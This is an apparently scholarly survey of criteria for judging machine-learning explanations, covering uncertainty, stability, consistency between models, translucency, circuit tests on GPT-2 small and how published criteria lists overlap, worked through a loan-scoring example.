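| Method | What could have been different | What the interval is meant to contain |
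|---|---|---|
| Sampled Shapley values, as in Goldwasser and Hooker | The orders drawn | The exact attribution for one output |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | The altered inputs tried | The weights of the best-fitting weighted sum |
| Zhu and colleagues | A few extra training cases | The attribution for one output of a tree with updated probabilities |
| Whitehouse and colleagues | The people in the dataset | A feature's average importance for the real outcome |

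Calibrated Explanations, a method described in *Fast Calibrated Explanations* (2024), covers both meanings of certainty. It gives a calibrated prediction with an interval, and a weight with an interval for each feature.

### Stability between similar cases

Stability, or how little an explanation changes between similar inputs to the same model, matters because people often assume that an explanation for one case also applies to a nearly identical one. Subhash and colleagues set out the main metrics. In the formulas below, E(x) is the explanation for input x, and x′ is any input within a chosen distance of x:

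maximum sensitivity = largest distance between E(x′) and E(x)

local Lipschitz ratio = largest value of [distance between E(x′) and E(x)] ÷ [distance between x′ and x]

average sensitivity = average distance between E(x′) and E(x)

Lower values mean greater stability. Yeh and colleagues proposed the first metric, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola the second, and Bhatt and colleagues the third.

The peaked utilisation model, whose score rises until 60% utilisation and then falls, shows how they differ. An applicant at 59%, and every input within 2 percentage points of that, can be given two explanations. One is the gradient, which is 0.075 points per percentage point below the peak and −0.05 above it. The other is the attribution, which is the difference in score from the reference applicant.

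| | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Value at 59% | 0.075 | 2.925 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Average sensitivity | 0.031 | 0.059 |
| Largest change as a share of the value at 59% | 167% | 5% |

The gradient looks more stable than the attribution on maximum and average sensitivity, although its sign reverses at the peak. According to the gradient, further borrowing raises the score of an applicant at 59% and lowers the score of one at 61%. The attribution hardly changes, but its values are much larger, so even small relative changes add a lot to these sensitivity measures. Subhash's team reports that Agarwal and colleagues use percentage changes to make methods comparable.

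The Lipschitz ratio is especially sensitive to abrupt changes close to the input. For an applicant at 59.9%, the gradient's maximum sensitivity is still 0.125, but its Lipschitz ratio is ten times higher, at 1.25, because the reversal is only 0.1 percentage points away. Average sensitivity depends less on a single jump. It is also easier to estimate, since a random sample of nearby inputs is enough, whereas the other two metrics require a search for the worst case.

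Sampling is one of several causes of instability. Two applicants with identical files could receive different explanations if a program draws 25 new orders for each. Utilisation might get 1.60 for one applicant, ranking last of the four entries, and 2.56 for the other, ranking second. Slack and colleagues call such changes between runs "inconsistency", a word that other researchers reserve for differences between models.

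Another cause is noise in the gradients of neural networks, which can differ sharply between similar inputs even when the output barely changes. Averaging the explanations of nearby inputs reduces this noise, and Subhash and colleagues cite work showing that averaging can make explanations more faithful as well as more stable.

The model itself may also change quickly, and then a faithful explanation has to change with it. Molnar writes that high stability is always desirable, except when a small change to the input strongly changes the prediction. This exception seems too narrow. In the peaked model, the scores at 59% and 61% differ by only 0.025, but the effect of further borrowing really reverses between them.

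Attackers can also exploit instability. Ghorbani and colleagues (2017), as described by Subhash's team, searched step by step for changes to an image that are too small to see and leave the model's answer the same, but lower the importance of the pixels that the explanation had ranked highest. In a medical scan, such a change could move the highlighting away from a tumour. The doctor would have no warning, because the scan and the diagnosis would both look unchanged. Low average sensitivity gives little protection, since an attacker needs only one input where the explanation is unstable.

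### Consistency between equally good models

Consistency, the similarity of explanations between models with similar predictions, is not always desirable, because equally accurate models can rely on different features (the Rashomon effect). The second lender's model from earlier, 9.5 × (short history × high utilisation), gives the refused applicant the same score of 9.5 as the original model. Its B-Shap attributions are 4.75 each for short history and high utilisation, and 0 for the other two entries. The original model's attributions are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, in the same order. The two rankings have a correlation of −0.94, yet both sets of attributions are exact. A method that made them agree would misrepresent at least one of the models.

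Such disagreement is common in practice. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) compared pairs of models that gave the same yes-or-no predictions, making 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the rank correlation between the models' SHAP attributions was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, but tree-based models often disagreed with weighted sums. For one defendant whom both types of model rated high-risk, SHAP attributed the tree-based model's rating mainly to prior convictions and the weighted sum's mainly to age.

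Thackshanaramana argues that more data would not close this gap if features interact in the real world. A tree can represent the joint effect of a short history and high utilisation, but a weighted sum has to divide it among separate features. The lender's choice of model type can therefore determine which reasons an applicant receives, even when the decision is the same.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, turn this into a principle they call model relativism. Explanations of equally good models should match only when the models work in the same way. Otherwise, they should reveal the differences so that people can choose between the models. A bank might reject one of two equally accurate models after learning that it uses applicants' sex.

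A dishonest lender could try to hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP, which test a model on artificial inputs. The lender could build a model that discriminates against real applicants but not against artificial ones. Rawal and colleagues propose a metric, AXE, that uses only real cases. It takes the features an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases most similar on those features, and checks whether the model's outputs for those cases predict its output for the case being explained. AXE detected the deception every time in their tests.

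But a feature can predict a model's output even if the model doesn't use it. Eight of the 100 past applicants in the fidelity example had both a delinquency and recent inquiries, and the second lender's model would refuse seven of them at a cut-off of 6. AXE could therefore rate "delinquency and inquiries" as a good explanation of a model that ignores both.

Whether consistency is desirable depends on the question. A refused applicant needs to know about the one model that made the decision, but a researcher looking for the causes of a disease should worry if equally accurate models rely on different genes. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reviews work showing that, in such cases, importance is better reported as a range across all the good models. Across the two loan models, delinquency's contribution for this applicant ranges from 0 to 3.

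### Whether people use the information

Confidence figures are useful only if people rely on the model more when it is likely to be right. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 people, who judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants gave their own answer first, then decided whether to use the model's. Some saw how many times out of 10 the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that the model was well calibrated.

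People who saw the model's confidence figures used its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. People who did not see them relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. But the figures did not make people's final answers more accurate. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model even when its confidence was low. Confidence figures might help more when the person knows something relevant that the model does not, as a credit officer who has spoken to the applicant might.

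In a second experiment, nine people saw Shapley values as coloured bars instead of confidence figures. Zhang and colleagues had thought the bars might look indecisive when the model was unsure, and so warn people. They found no such effect, though nine people are too few to rule out a modest one.

A later experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), also found that explanations did not help people judge how far to rely on a system. Participants were told that the system was right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% once they saw its answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. People who were more confident at the start were less likely to accept an answer that contradicted their own.

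These experiments concern confidence in the prediction. Slack and colleagues instead tested a measure of confidence in the explanation, with 31 people who had a background in computer science. For each picture of a handwritten digit, they used their measure to choose the best BayesLIME explanation and a standard fidelity score to choose the best LIME one. They then hid the parts of the picture ranked highest in each explanation. People misread 30.7% of the digits with the BayesLIME parts hidden and 25.7% with the LIME parts hidden, which suggests that the parts found using the new measure were more informative. But the participants never saw an interval, so the experiment did not test whether people can use one.

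## Translucency and translucence: two meanings of one word

An interval shows how far the numbers in an explanation might be off, but not which cases the explanation covers or what comparison it is based on. Some researchers call openness about such limits translucence. Translucency, an older criterion with a similar name, is how much an explanation method relies on the model's internal workings.

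### Rules from inside and outside a network

Translucency is one of five dimensions in the 1995 taxonomy by Andrews and colleagues. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) ranks it as the most important because it defines an algorithm's whole approach. The taxonomy's three classes are decompositional, pedagogical and eclectic.

A small network that makes the loan decision shows how the two meanings differ. Its one hidden unit, between the inputs and the output, switches on only when a file shows both a short history and high utilisation. The output unit adds 4 points if the hidden unit is on, 3 for a delinquency and 2.5 for recent inquiries. The network refuses the loan if the total exceeds 6.

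A decompositional method extracts rules from each unit and then combines them. SUBSET, for example, looks for groups of signals strong enough to switch a unit on. At the output unit, no single signal exceeds the threshold of 6. The hidden unit and a delinquency together give 7, and the hidden unit and inquiries give 6.5, but a delinquency and inquiries give only 5.5. The hidden unit needs both of its inputs to switch on. Combining these results gives the two exact rules stated earlier, which refuse applicants with a short history, high utilisation and at least one of the other two entries.

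Larger networks produce far more rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, limited SUBSET's search and still got about 300 rules for each of two problems in molecular biology. Their own algorithm, MofN, groups connections with similar weights and gives each connection its group's average weight. If it groups the loan network's connections with weights of 3 and 2.5, both weights become 2.75. The output unit then needs only one rule, which is to refuse if the hidden unit is on and the file shows at least one of the other two entries.

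A pedagogical method treats the network as a closed box. TREPAN, which grows a decision tree from the network's answers, belongs to this class. As Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, explain, it extends the tree wherever it can gain the most fidelity:

priority of a branch = share of cases that reach it × (1 − fidelity of the tree for those cases)

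A branch that receives 20% of cases with 70% fidelity scores 0.06, so it takes priority over one that receives 50% of cases with 95% fidelity, which scores 0.025. TREPAN considers at least 1,000 cases before each split and generates new ones if the training data contain too few. On four datasets, the finished trees agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases.

The made-up cases would be useful for the loan model because most past applicants had either all four entries or at most one. Files with two or three of the entries would expose the mistakes of the earlier surrogate that rejects anyone with both a delinquency and recent inquiries.

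An eclectic method examines the units but extracts rules that link inputs directly to outputs. For the loan network, it might find from the connections that a short history matters only through the hidden unit, then run the network on files that vary history and utilisation together. Zhou's example is the DEDEC algorithm, which ranks the inputs by their relation to the network's outputs. But *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) groups DEDEC with the closed-box methods, so the boundary between the classes is not sharp. Zhou also reports that *Truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998) added a fourth class, mainly for algorithms that describe networks that process sequences as machines moving between a fixed set of states.

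### Translucency and portability today

Researchers now apply the term to explanations of any kind of model. *Properties of Explanations*, a textbook chapter, assigns zero translucency to methods that only change inputs and observe predictions. *Towards Quantification of Explainability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Islam, Eberle and Ghafoor, 2019) places explanations that use the coefficients of a linear regression at the other extreme.

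| Method | What it uses | Translucency | Models it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, KernelSHAP, TREPAN | Inputs and outputs | None | Almost any |
| Gradient | Parameters, to trace the output's rate of change back to each input | Some | Mainly neural networks |
| Circuit analysis | Signals of individual components | High | Neural networks, usually one at a time |
| Reading coefficients | The parameters themselves | High | Weighted sums |

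A gradient program normally works backwards through the network's layers, but it returns only one number per feature. A researcher without access to the layers can often get nearly the same number by changing each feature slightly. In the peaked utilisation model, for example, the scores at 58.5% and 59.5% differ by 0.075, which is exactly the gradient at 59%. High translucency therefore doesn't mean the explanation itself reveals much about the model's internals.

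*Machine Learning Interpretability* (Carvalho, Pereira and Cardoso, 2019) describes portability, the range of models a method can handle, as inversely proportional to translucency. A method that relies on a model's internals works only on models with the same kind of internals. This is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. LIME has no translucency, yet *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) notes that LIME's official implementation can explain a classifier only if the classifier outputs probabilities. It would not work on a loan model that returned just "approve" or "refuse".

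Portability matters most when a company offers its model only through an online interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Only the company's staff can then examine the model's circuits. Outside researchers can use methods such as TREPAN, but these may need thousands of queries, and the company might change the model between queries. If the interface returns decisions without scores, outsiders also cannot compute metrics such as comprehensiveness in their usual form.

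Outsiders are also easier to deceive. The dishonest lender described earlier used a model that discriminated against real applicants but not against artificial ones. An auditor who can only send artificial files would see no discrimination, though one with access to the model's internals might find the part that distinguishes the two kinds of applicant.

### Why looking inside does not guarantee fidelity

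Access to a network's internals can help a method achieve high fidelity. According to *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, decompositional methods generally describe a network more accurately than pedagogical ones, although they struggle with large networks. The paper's own decompositional method, EC-DT, converts a network into an exactly equivalent decision tree.

But many methods simplify what they find. SUBSET and MofN assume that each unit is almost fully on or fully off. Suppose the loan network's hidden unit instead gives a signal of 0.4 when only one of its two entries is present. An applicant with high utilisation, a delinquency and recent inquiries then scores 0.4 × 4 + 3 + 2.5 = 7.1, and the network refuses the loan. The extracted rules would approve it, because they count the hidden unit as off.

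Towell and Shavlik also warn that weak connections left out of the rules can add up. A delinquency and recent inquiries give 5.5 points, which means approval. Three minor entries worth 0.2 points each would raise the score to 6.1, and the network would refuse a loan that the rules approve. MofN adds another source of error by changing the network's weights and thresholds before extracting rules, so its rules begin as an exact description of the simplified network, not the original.

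### Three tests for a circuit

Researchers who analyse circuits must also check whether the components they found account for the network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed three tests and applied them to a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name.

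In the formulas below, M is the whole network, C is the circuit, and F is the average score when only the listed components are working. K is any group of components in the circuit, and v is a component outside K.

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

completeness gap = |F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

minimality score of v = largest value, over all K, of |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole network. It is complete if the two still perform alike after a researcher disables the same components in both. It is minimal if every component has a high minimality score, meaning that the component makes a difference in at least one situation.

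Completeness and minimality matter because networks can contain backups. Suppose the loan network has a copy of its hidden unit that acts only when the original is disabled, and an idle unit that never affects the score. The table shows tests of three proposed circuits on the refused applicant. Any disabled component has its signal set to 0.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful? | Complete? | Minimal? |
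|---|---|---|---|
| Main hidden unit, delinquency, inquiries | Yes, both score 9.5 | No, without the main unit the network scores 9.5 and the circuit 5.5 | Yes |
| The same, with the backup | Yes | Yes | Yes, since the backup adds 4 points without the main unit |
| The same, with the backup and the idle unit | Yes | Yes | No, since the idle unit never matters |

GPT-2 small has backups of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled the components that copy the right name, others took over part of the work. Their final circuit of 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words, kept 87% of the full model's performance on the task. They concluded that the tests supported their explanation but also revealed gaps in it.

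All three tests depend on how the researcher disables a component. For example, if a circuit for the original loan network contains only the delinquency and inquiries inputs, the researcher has to disable the hidden unit by replacing its signal, and several replacements are reasonable.

| Signal that replaces the hidden unit's | Points it adds | Circuit's score | Share of the full 9.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
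| Zero | 0 | 5.5 | 58% |
| Average over all 100 past applicants (0.09) | 0.36 | 5.86 | 62% |
| Average over the 8 refused applicants (1) | 4 | 9.5 | 100% |

With the last replacement, the circuit looks perfectly faithful even though it leaves out a hidden unit worth 4 points. That unit was on for every refused applicant, so replacing its signal with their average changes nothing. The earlier study of three published circuits, *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, found that scores in real language models were also highly sensitive to such choices. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement, just as an attribution is without knowing the reference input.

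### How translucence came to mean openness about limits

Liao and colleagues define a translucent explanation as one that is transparent about its limitations, such as the conditions under which it holds. They cite a survey by Carvalho and colleagues for this criterion. But the survey's list of properties uses "translucency" in its older sense, which is how far a method relies on looking into the model's inner workings.

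The newer meaning is much closer to a criterion that Sokol and Flach call "contextfullness", which Liao and colleagues give as another name for translucence. Sokol and Flach want an explanation to state the conditions under which it holds, its known oddities and its similarities to other cases, so that readers can judge how far they may generalise it. Elsewhere in their paper, they use "translucent" for openness about the data and model behind an explanation, and cite Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, whose 2018 list includes translucency. This use falls between the two meanings and may have helped the word's meaning to shift.

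The phrase "social translucence" originated separately, in research on online groups. Erickson and Kellogg introduced it in 2000 for systems that make people's activity visible to one another, so that they are aware of each other and feel accountable for what they do. For example, a chat program can show who else is present without explaining any model.

### A translucent refusal letter

The B-Shap attribution for the refused applicant (short history 2, high utilisation 2, delinquency 3, inquiries 2.5) doesn't mention the reference applicant or the interaction between the first two entries. A translucent explanation could read:

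> We compared your file with that of an approved applicant who had none of the entries below. Your past late payment added 3 points to your score, and recent checks by other lenders added 2.5. Your short credit history and high use of available credit together added 4 points. High use of credit counts only when the history is also short, so changing either would remove all 4 points. We refuse applicants who score above 6. These figures apply to your current file and our current model. They do not show what causes people to default.

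The points still sum to 9.5, but a reader can now use the letter to work out the correct score of 5.5 with lower utilisation, which they could not do from the attribution alone. They can also correctly predict the effects of all four changes to the file that readers of the earlier two-reason letter would get wrong.

The letter's last sentence addresses another limit. Sokol and Flach ask developers to tell users when an explanation is not causal, because a change that alters the model's decision may not affect the outcome the model predicts. Lower utilisation would get this applicant approved but might not make repayment more likely.

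Translucence in this sense does not depend on translucency. The table gives an example of each combination. The first row uses the applicant at 59% utilisation in the peaked model, and the second uses the refused applicant.

| | Discloses its limits | Does not disclose them |
|---|---|---|
| Method uses the model's internals | Gradient with a condition: "Each extra percentage point of utilisation adds 0.075 points, but only up to 60%." | Gradient alone: "Each extra percentage point of utilisation adds 0.075 points." |
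| Method uses only inputs and outputs | The letter above, which a researcher could write after running the model on all 16 combinations of entries | The four B-Shap numbers |

Developers may know about limits of an explanation method that users are never told about. In their fact sheet for LIME, Sokol and Flach warn that, for tabular data, the standard implementation sorts values into ranges before it creates altered inputs. As a result, these inputs resemble the whole dataset more than they resemble cases close to the one being explained, although LIME gives closer inputs more weight. A user who sees only LIME's chart of feature weights does not get this warning.

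The same fact sheet marks contextfullness as "not applicable" because LIME's explanations do not generalise beyond a single case. This seems mistaken, since a user who doesn't know about that restriction may apply the explanation to a similar case. Sokol and Flach themselves say that context can make an explanation "explicitly local".

### Rules that come with their range

Some methods build a statement of limits into the explanation. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also created LIME, introduced one in *Anchors* (2018). An anchor is a rule that is enough to fix the model's prediction in nearly all cases, whatever the values of the other features. It comes with two numbers:

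precision = share of the cases meeting the rule's conditions that get the same prediction

coverage = share of all cases that meet the rule's conditions

The method starts with an empty rule and adds conditions. It looks for rules that reach a chosen precision, such as 95%, and prefers the one with the highest coverage. It needs only the model's outputs, so it has no translucency in the older sense.

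For example, in the loan model with a cut-off of 6, none of the four entries alone reaches 95% precision on the 100 past applicants. The table shows some longer rules that might explain the refusal.

| Conditions | Coverage, past applicants | Precision, past applicants | Precision, all 16 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 8% | 88% | 25% |
| Short history, high utilisation | 9% | 89% | 75% |
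| Short history, delinquency | 8% | 100% | 50% |
| Short history, high utilisation, delinquency | 8% | 100% | 100% |

The rule "short history and delinquency", which is shorter than the last rule, is perfectly precise for past applicants only because every past applicant with those two entries also had high utilisation. For an applicant with a short history, a delinquency and low utilisation, the rule would predict a refusal but the model would approve the loan. The shorter rule therefore looks like the better anchor only when judged on past applicants. Precision and coverage depend on the set of cases used to compute them, so an explanation that gives 100% precision without specifying those cases can mislead.

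Coverage is also a narrower idea than translucence. Sokol and Flach use the same calculation to measure completeness, their term for how well an explanation generalises to other cases. (This is unrelated to completeness for circuits.) An explanation can have low coverage and still be fully translucent if it makes clear that it applies to very few people.

### Measuring translucence

Liao and colleagues call translucence underexplored and advise measuring it by whether an explanation exposes its true limitations. Subhash and colleagues found that almost all the formulas in the literature for evaluating explanations measure robustness, fidelity, compactness or homogeneity (whether explanations are equally good for different groups of people). None of these four properties concerns whether an explanation discloses its limits.

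Running the model on cases inside and outside an explanation's stated limits would be a better test than counting disclaimers, because "this explanation may be inaccurate" is true of almost any explanation and doesn't help anyone decide when to use it. For the gradient of 0.075 "up to 60%", the score should rise at that rate just below 60% but not above it, as happens in the peaked model. If the explanation said "up to 59.5%" instead, it would be correct within its limits, but the limits would be needlessly narrow.

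This test requires a condition precise enough to check, and it doesn't show whether readers notice or understand the condition. Researchers could test that by giving people an explanation and several new cases, then asking which cases it applies to. They would count how often people use the explanation where it fails and how often they reject it where it holds, then compare these counts with those for people who saw the same explanation without the condition.

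The user study in *Anchors* came close to measuring the benefit of translucence. Participants predicted a model's answers for new cases and could reply "I don't know" when they were unsure. Their predictions were more precise and took less effort with anchors than with LIME's weights or no explanation. But anchors differ from LIME's weights in form as well as in having clear conditions, so the study could not isolate that benefit.

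## How the published lists of criteria overlap

Translucence is one of several criteria with confusing names. "Soundness", "correctness" and "faithfulness" can all mean fidelity, while "completeness" has at least five meanings. Several research teams and two official bodies have published lists or guides that might reduce the confusion. These overlap, but they differ partly because the teams collected their criteria in different ways.

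### How the teams built their lists

Sokol and Flach wanted every explanation method to come with a fact sheet. They gathered criteria that other researchers in computer science and the social sciences had proposed, or had used without stating them. Their fact sheet has 36 items in five groups. Many items, such as the kinds of data a method accepts, describe the method without judging it. The 11 usability items and four safety items are closer to criteria for a good explanation. An unusual one is chronology, which reflects people's preference for explanations that cite recent events. For example, if three outstanding loans count equally against an applicant, people find the most recent one the most natural reason for a refusal.

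Liao and colleagues searched for papers up to December 2020 and focused on those that contained a list or framework. They worded each of their 12 criteria as a sentence that people could rate in a survey. They cite Sokol and Flach's fact sheets as a source for eight of the 12, so when both lists use the same name, Liao and colleagues usually took it from the fact sheets.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) proposed 12 properties of good explanations, called Co-12, in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They drew the properties from conceptual writing about good explanations and merged terms with similar meanings. They then used the properties to sort 361 conference papers from 2014 to 2020, so this review shows how researchers evaluate explanations, not which properties a good explanation needs. Of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method, one in three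 supported it only with selected examples, and one in five tested it on users.

Subhash and colleagues started from formulas instead of names. They went through five years of papers from two machine-learning conferences, followed the citations, searched for the key terms they found, and rewrote the formulas in one notation. Nearly all the formulas fell into four families: robustness, fidelity, compactness and homogeneity. They present this as reducing Nauta's 12 properties to four, but the list is also shorter because it omits properties that formulas about explanations and models don't cover, such as controllability, which is whether users can influence the explanation.

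Homogeneity is missing from the other lists. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a loan model for 99% of 600 men and 94% of 400 women. Its overall fidelity is 97%, but its fidelity is 5 percentage points lower for women than for men. One of the formulas that Subhash's team collected averages such gaps over all pairs of groups. Another uses the largest amount by which any group falls below the overall fidelity, which is 3 points here.

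The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* in 2021. Under its principles, a system should give reasons for its outputs ("explanation"), the intended audience should understand them ("meaningful"), and they should correctly reflect how the system produced the output ("explanation accuracy"). The system should also operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough ("knowledge limits"). This last principle resembles translucence but concerns the system's limits, not the explanation's. Following it would stop the loan model from scoring a file with 300% utilisation, but wouldn't require a refusal letter to explain that high utilisation counts only when the credit history is short.

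The international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) published the first edition of TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability, in September 2025. A technical specification has a lower status than a full international standard, and ISO uses one when a subject is still developing. TS 6254 describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of groups such as industry, academia and policymakers. The table below omits it because it is more a guide to meeting those objectives than a list of qualities.

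In *Unifying VXAI*, included in the table, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) tried to establish a common vocabulary. They compared earlier lists, collected metrics from 362 publications and arrived at seven criteria, all of which researchers can measure without human subjects.

| Property | Sokol and Flach | Liao and colleagues | Nauta and colleagues | Subhash and colleagues | Dembinsky and colleagues | NIST |
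|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Soundness | Faithfulness | Correctness | Faithfulness or fidelity | Fidelity | Explanation accuracy |
| Includes everything the model uses | – | Completeness | Completeness | Part of fidelity | Part of fidelity | – |
| Applies to many cases | Completeness | Completeness | – | – | – | – |
| Every case gets an explanation | – | – | – | – | Coverage | Explanation |
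| Stability between similar inputs | Consistent | Stability | Continuity | Robustness or sensitivity | Continuity | – |
| Same explanation when repeated | Stable | – | Consistency | – | Consistency | – |
| Consistency between models | Consistent | – | Consistency, in part | Part of robustness | Left out | – |
| Compactness | Parsimony | Compactness | Compactness | Complexity or compactness | Parsimony | – |
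| Comprehensibility | Complexity | Comprehensibility | Covariate complexity, composition | – | Left out | Meaningful |
| Fits what people already believe | Coherence | Coherence | Coherence | Left out | Plausibility | – |
| Answers "why not?" | – | – | Contrastivity | – | Part of plausibility | – |
| Reports certainty | Explanation quality | Certainty | Confidence | Left out | Left out | Part of knowledge limits |
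| Translucence | Contextfullness | Translucence | – | Left out | – | – |
| Tells the user something new | Novelty | Novelty | – | – | – | – |
| Flags an unusual input | Part of explanation quality | – | – | – | Left out | Part of knowledge limits |
| Suits the individual user | Personalisation | Personalisation | Context | – | Left out | Part of meaningful |
| Responds to the user | Interactiveness | Interactivity | Controllability | – | Left out | – |
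| Helps the user act | Actionability | Actionability | – | – | – | – |
| Equally good for all groups | – | – | – | Homogeneity | – | – |
| Computing effort | Computational complexity | – | Left out | – | Efficiency | – |

("Left out" means that the researchers discussed the property and decided against including it. A dash means that the list has no matching entry.)

### One property under many names

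Fidelity is the only property in all six lists, and it has the most names. Nauta and colleagues add the name "descriptive accuracy", which they contrast with the model's predictive accuracy. The word "descriptive" matters because "accuracy" alone in the 1995 and 2018 lists means how well the explanation predicts the real outcome.

These names refer to the same broad idea, but their measurements can differ. The earlier delinquency rule, which refuses anyone with both a delinquency and recent inquiries, agrees with the loan model for 98 of 100 past applicants. Sokol and Flach would count this agreement as soundness. Nauta's team would count it as output-completeness, one of their two kinds of completeness, which is how well an explanation agrees with the model's predictions. Subhash and colleagues use agreement as a measure of fidelity, though they define fidelity as capturing the model's true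 decision-making process, which this rule does not do.

The lists also differ on how to treat models that people can read directly. Sokol and Flach hold that soundness does not apply to them, since the model and the explanation are the same thing. Nauta and colleagues regard them as complete by definition. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest replacing fidelity with ordinary predictive performance. In a table of methods, the same readable loan formula could therefore get "not applicable", a perfect score, or its predictive accuracy, such as 80%.

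### One name for many properties

Nauta and colleagues describe correctness as "nothing but the truth" and completeness as "the whole truth". Researchers disagree about what an explanation must include to be complete. The loan example shows that an explanation can be complete in one sense and incomplete in another.

| Meaning of "complete" | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to many cases | The delinquency rule, which is right about 98 of 100 decisions | The translucent refusal letter, which covers one applicant's file |
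| Includes everything the model uses | The same letter, which mentions all four entries | The delinquency rule, which omits two entries |
| Gives the same outputs as the model | The history rule, which agrees for 99 of 100 applicants | A rule that refuses everyone, which agrees for 8 |
| Contributions add up to the difference in output | "Inquiries 9.5, everything else 0" | 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, which add up to 13.5 |

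The last row uses "completeness" in the sense that Dembinsky and colleagues trace to Sundararajan and colleagues (2017). An attribution can meet this requirement while giving all the points to one feature. The incomplete attribution in that row gives the exact effect of removing each entry alone, so it would be more useful to an applicant who can change only one thing.

Liao and colleagues accept either of the first two meanings. They define a complete explanation as one that covers all the components the AI uses or can generalise to many of its recommendations. Someone who rates completeness as important under this definition might want either property.

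A fifth meaning comes from models that first translate their inputs into concepts, such as "heavily indebted", and then predict from those. As Subhash's team sets it out, the score compares the accuracy possible from the concepts alone with the accuracy of the full model:

completeness of concepts = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of model − accuracy of guessing)

If guessing gives 50% accuracy, the concepts allow 80% and the model reaches 90%, the concepts are 75% complete. Subhash's team renames this score "concept-faithfulness" because it tests whether the concepts leave out anything important. Circuit completeness, described earlier, is a different measure.

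"Consistency" is at least as confusing. In an earlier example, two applicants with identical files got different contributions for utilisation because the program drew new random samples. Sokol and Flach would call the method unstable, and Nauta's team would call it inconsistent. For applicants whose files are similar but not identical, Sokol and Flach use "consistency", while Nauta's team uses "continuity". "Consistency" also appears in definitions of coherence, where it means agreement with what the user already knows.

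Comparisons between models add further meanings. Sokol and Flach want explanations of the same case to be comparable across models, because they would ideally like explanations to reflect the phenomenon being modelled, not a quirk of one model. Nauta and colleagues have a weaker requirement, that methods which observe only inputs and outputs give identical explanations for two models whose outputs are identical for every input. For example, a lender could replace "short history × high utilisation" in the loan formula with the product of their squares. With entries of 0 or 1, every score would stay the same, and so would the B-Shap attribution. But for the refused applicant, the gradient for each of the two entries would double from 4 to 8.

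The SHAP researchers use "consistency" for yet another requirement. As Subhash's team states it, if removing a feature lowers one model's score by at least as much as another's, the feature's attribution for that model must be at least as high. Removing high utilisation lowers the refused applicant's score by 4 points under the original lender's model and by 9.5 under the second lender's, and the B-Shap attributions are 2 and 4.75. These attributions and those for the other three entries satisfy the requirement. Yet the two lenders' attributions rank the entries in nearly opposite orders, so they are inconsistent in the 2018 sense.

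"Novelty" has two main meanings. In the 2018 list, an explanation should show when an input lies far from the training data, as a file with 300% utilisation would. Sokol and Flach, followed by Liao and colleagues, mean that the explanation tells users something they didn't know. A credit officer might be surprised to learn that utilisation counts only when the credit history is short, even if the applicant's file is ordinary. The two meanings can overlap, since Sokol and Flach give a rare feature value as an example of something surprising. Liao's team cites the survey by Carvalho and colleagues for novelty, although the survey uses the 2018 meaning. There is a similar mismatch for translucence.

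### Synonyms, correlations and implications

Two names are synonyms only if no explanation can have one property and lack the other. Compactness and comprehensibility are not synonyms, because an explanation such as "reason code 14" is compact but means nothing to an applicant. Liao and colleagues therefore list them separately, while noting that they can correlate.

Researchers can also put different properties under one heading because the properties are correlated. Sokol and Flach's "explanation quality" covers both the model's confidence and the correctness of the explanation, on the grounds that a poor prediction usually leads to an uninformative explanation. But a faithful explanation of a bad prediction can be very informative, since it may show a developer what went wrong.

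Some properties imply others. A stability metric that limits the largest change in an explanation among nearby inputs also limits the average change. The reverse does not hold, because a low average can include one large change.

A more useful implication, mentioned earlier, is that a faithful surrogate of an accurate model must be fairly accurate too. As a formula:

surrogate's error rate ≤ model's error rate + rate of disagreement between them

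When the surrogate is wrong about whether an applicant repays, either the model gave the same wrong answer or the two disagreed. The surrogate's errors therefore cannot outnumber the model's errors and the disagreements combined.

For yes-or-no predictions, the exact figure depends on how far the groups overlap:

surrogate's error rate = model's error rate + disagreement rate − 2 × rate at which the model is wrong and the surrogate disagrees

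The delinquency rule disagrees with the loan model for 2 of the 100 past applicants. Suppose the model is wrong about 10 of the 100. The rule then makes 12 errors if the model is right in both cases where they disagree, and 8 if the model is wrong in both.

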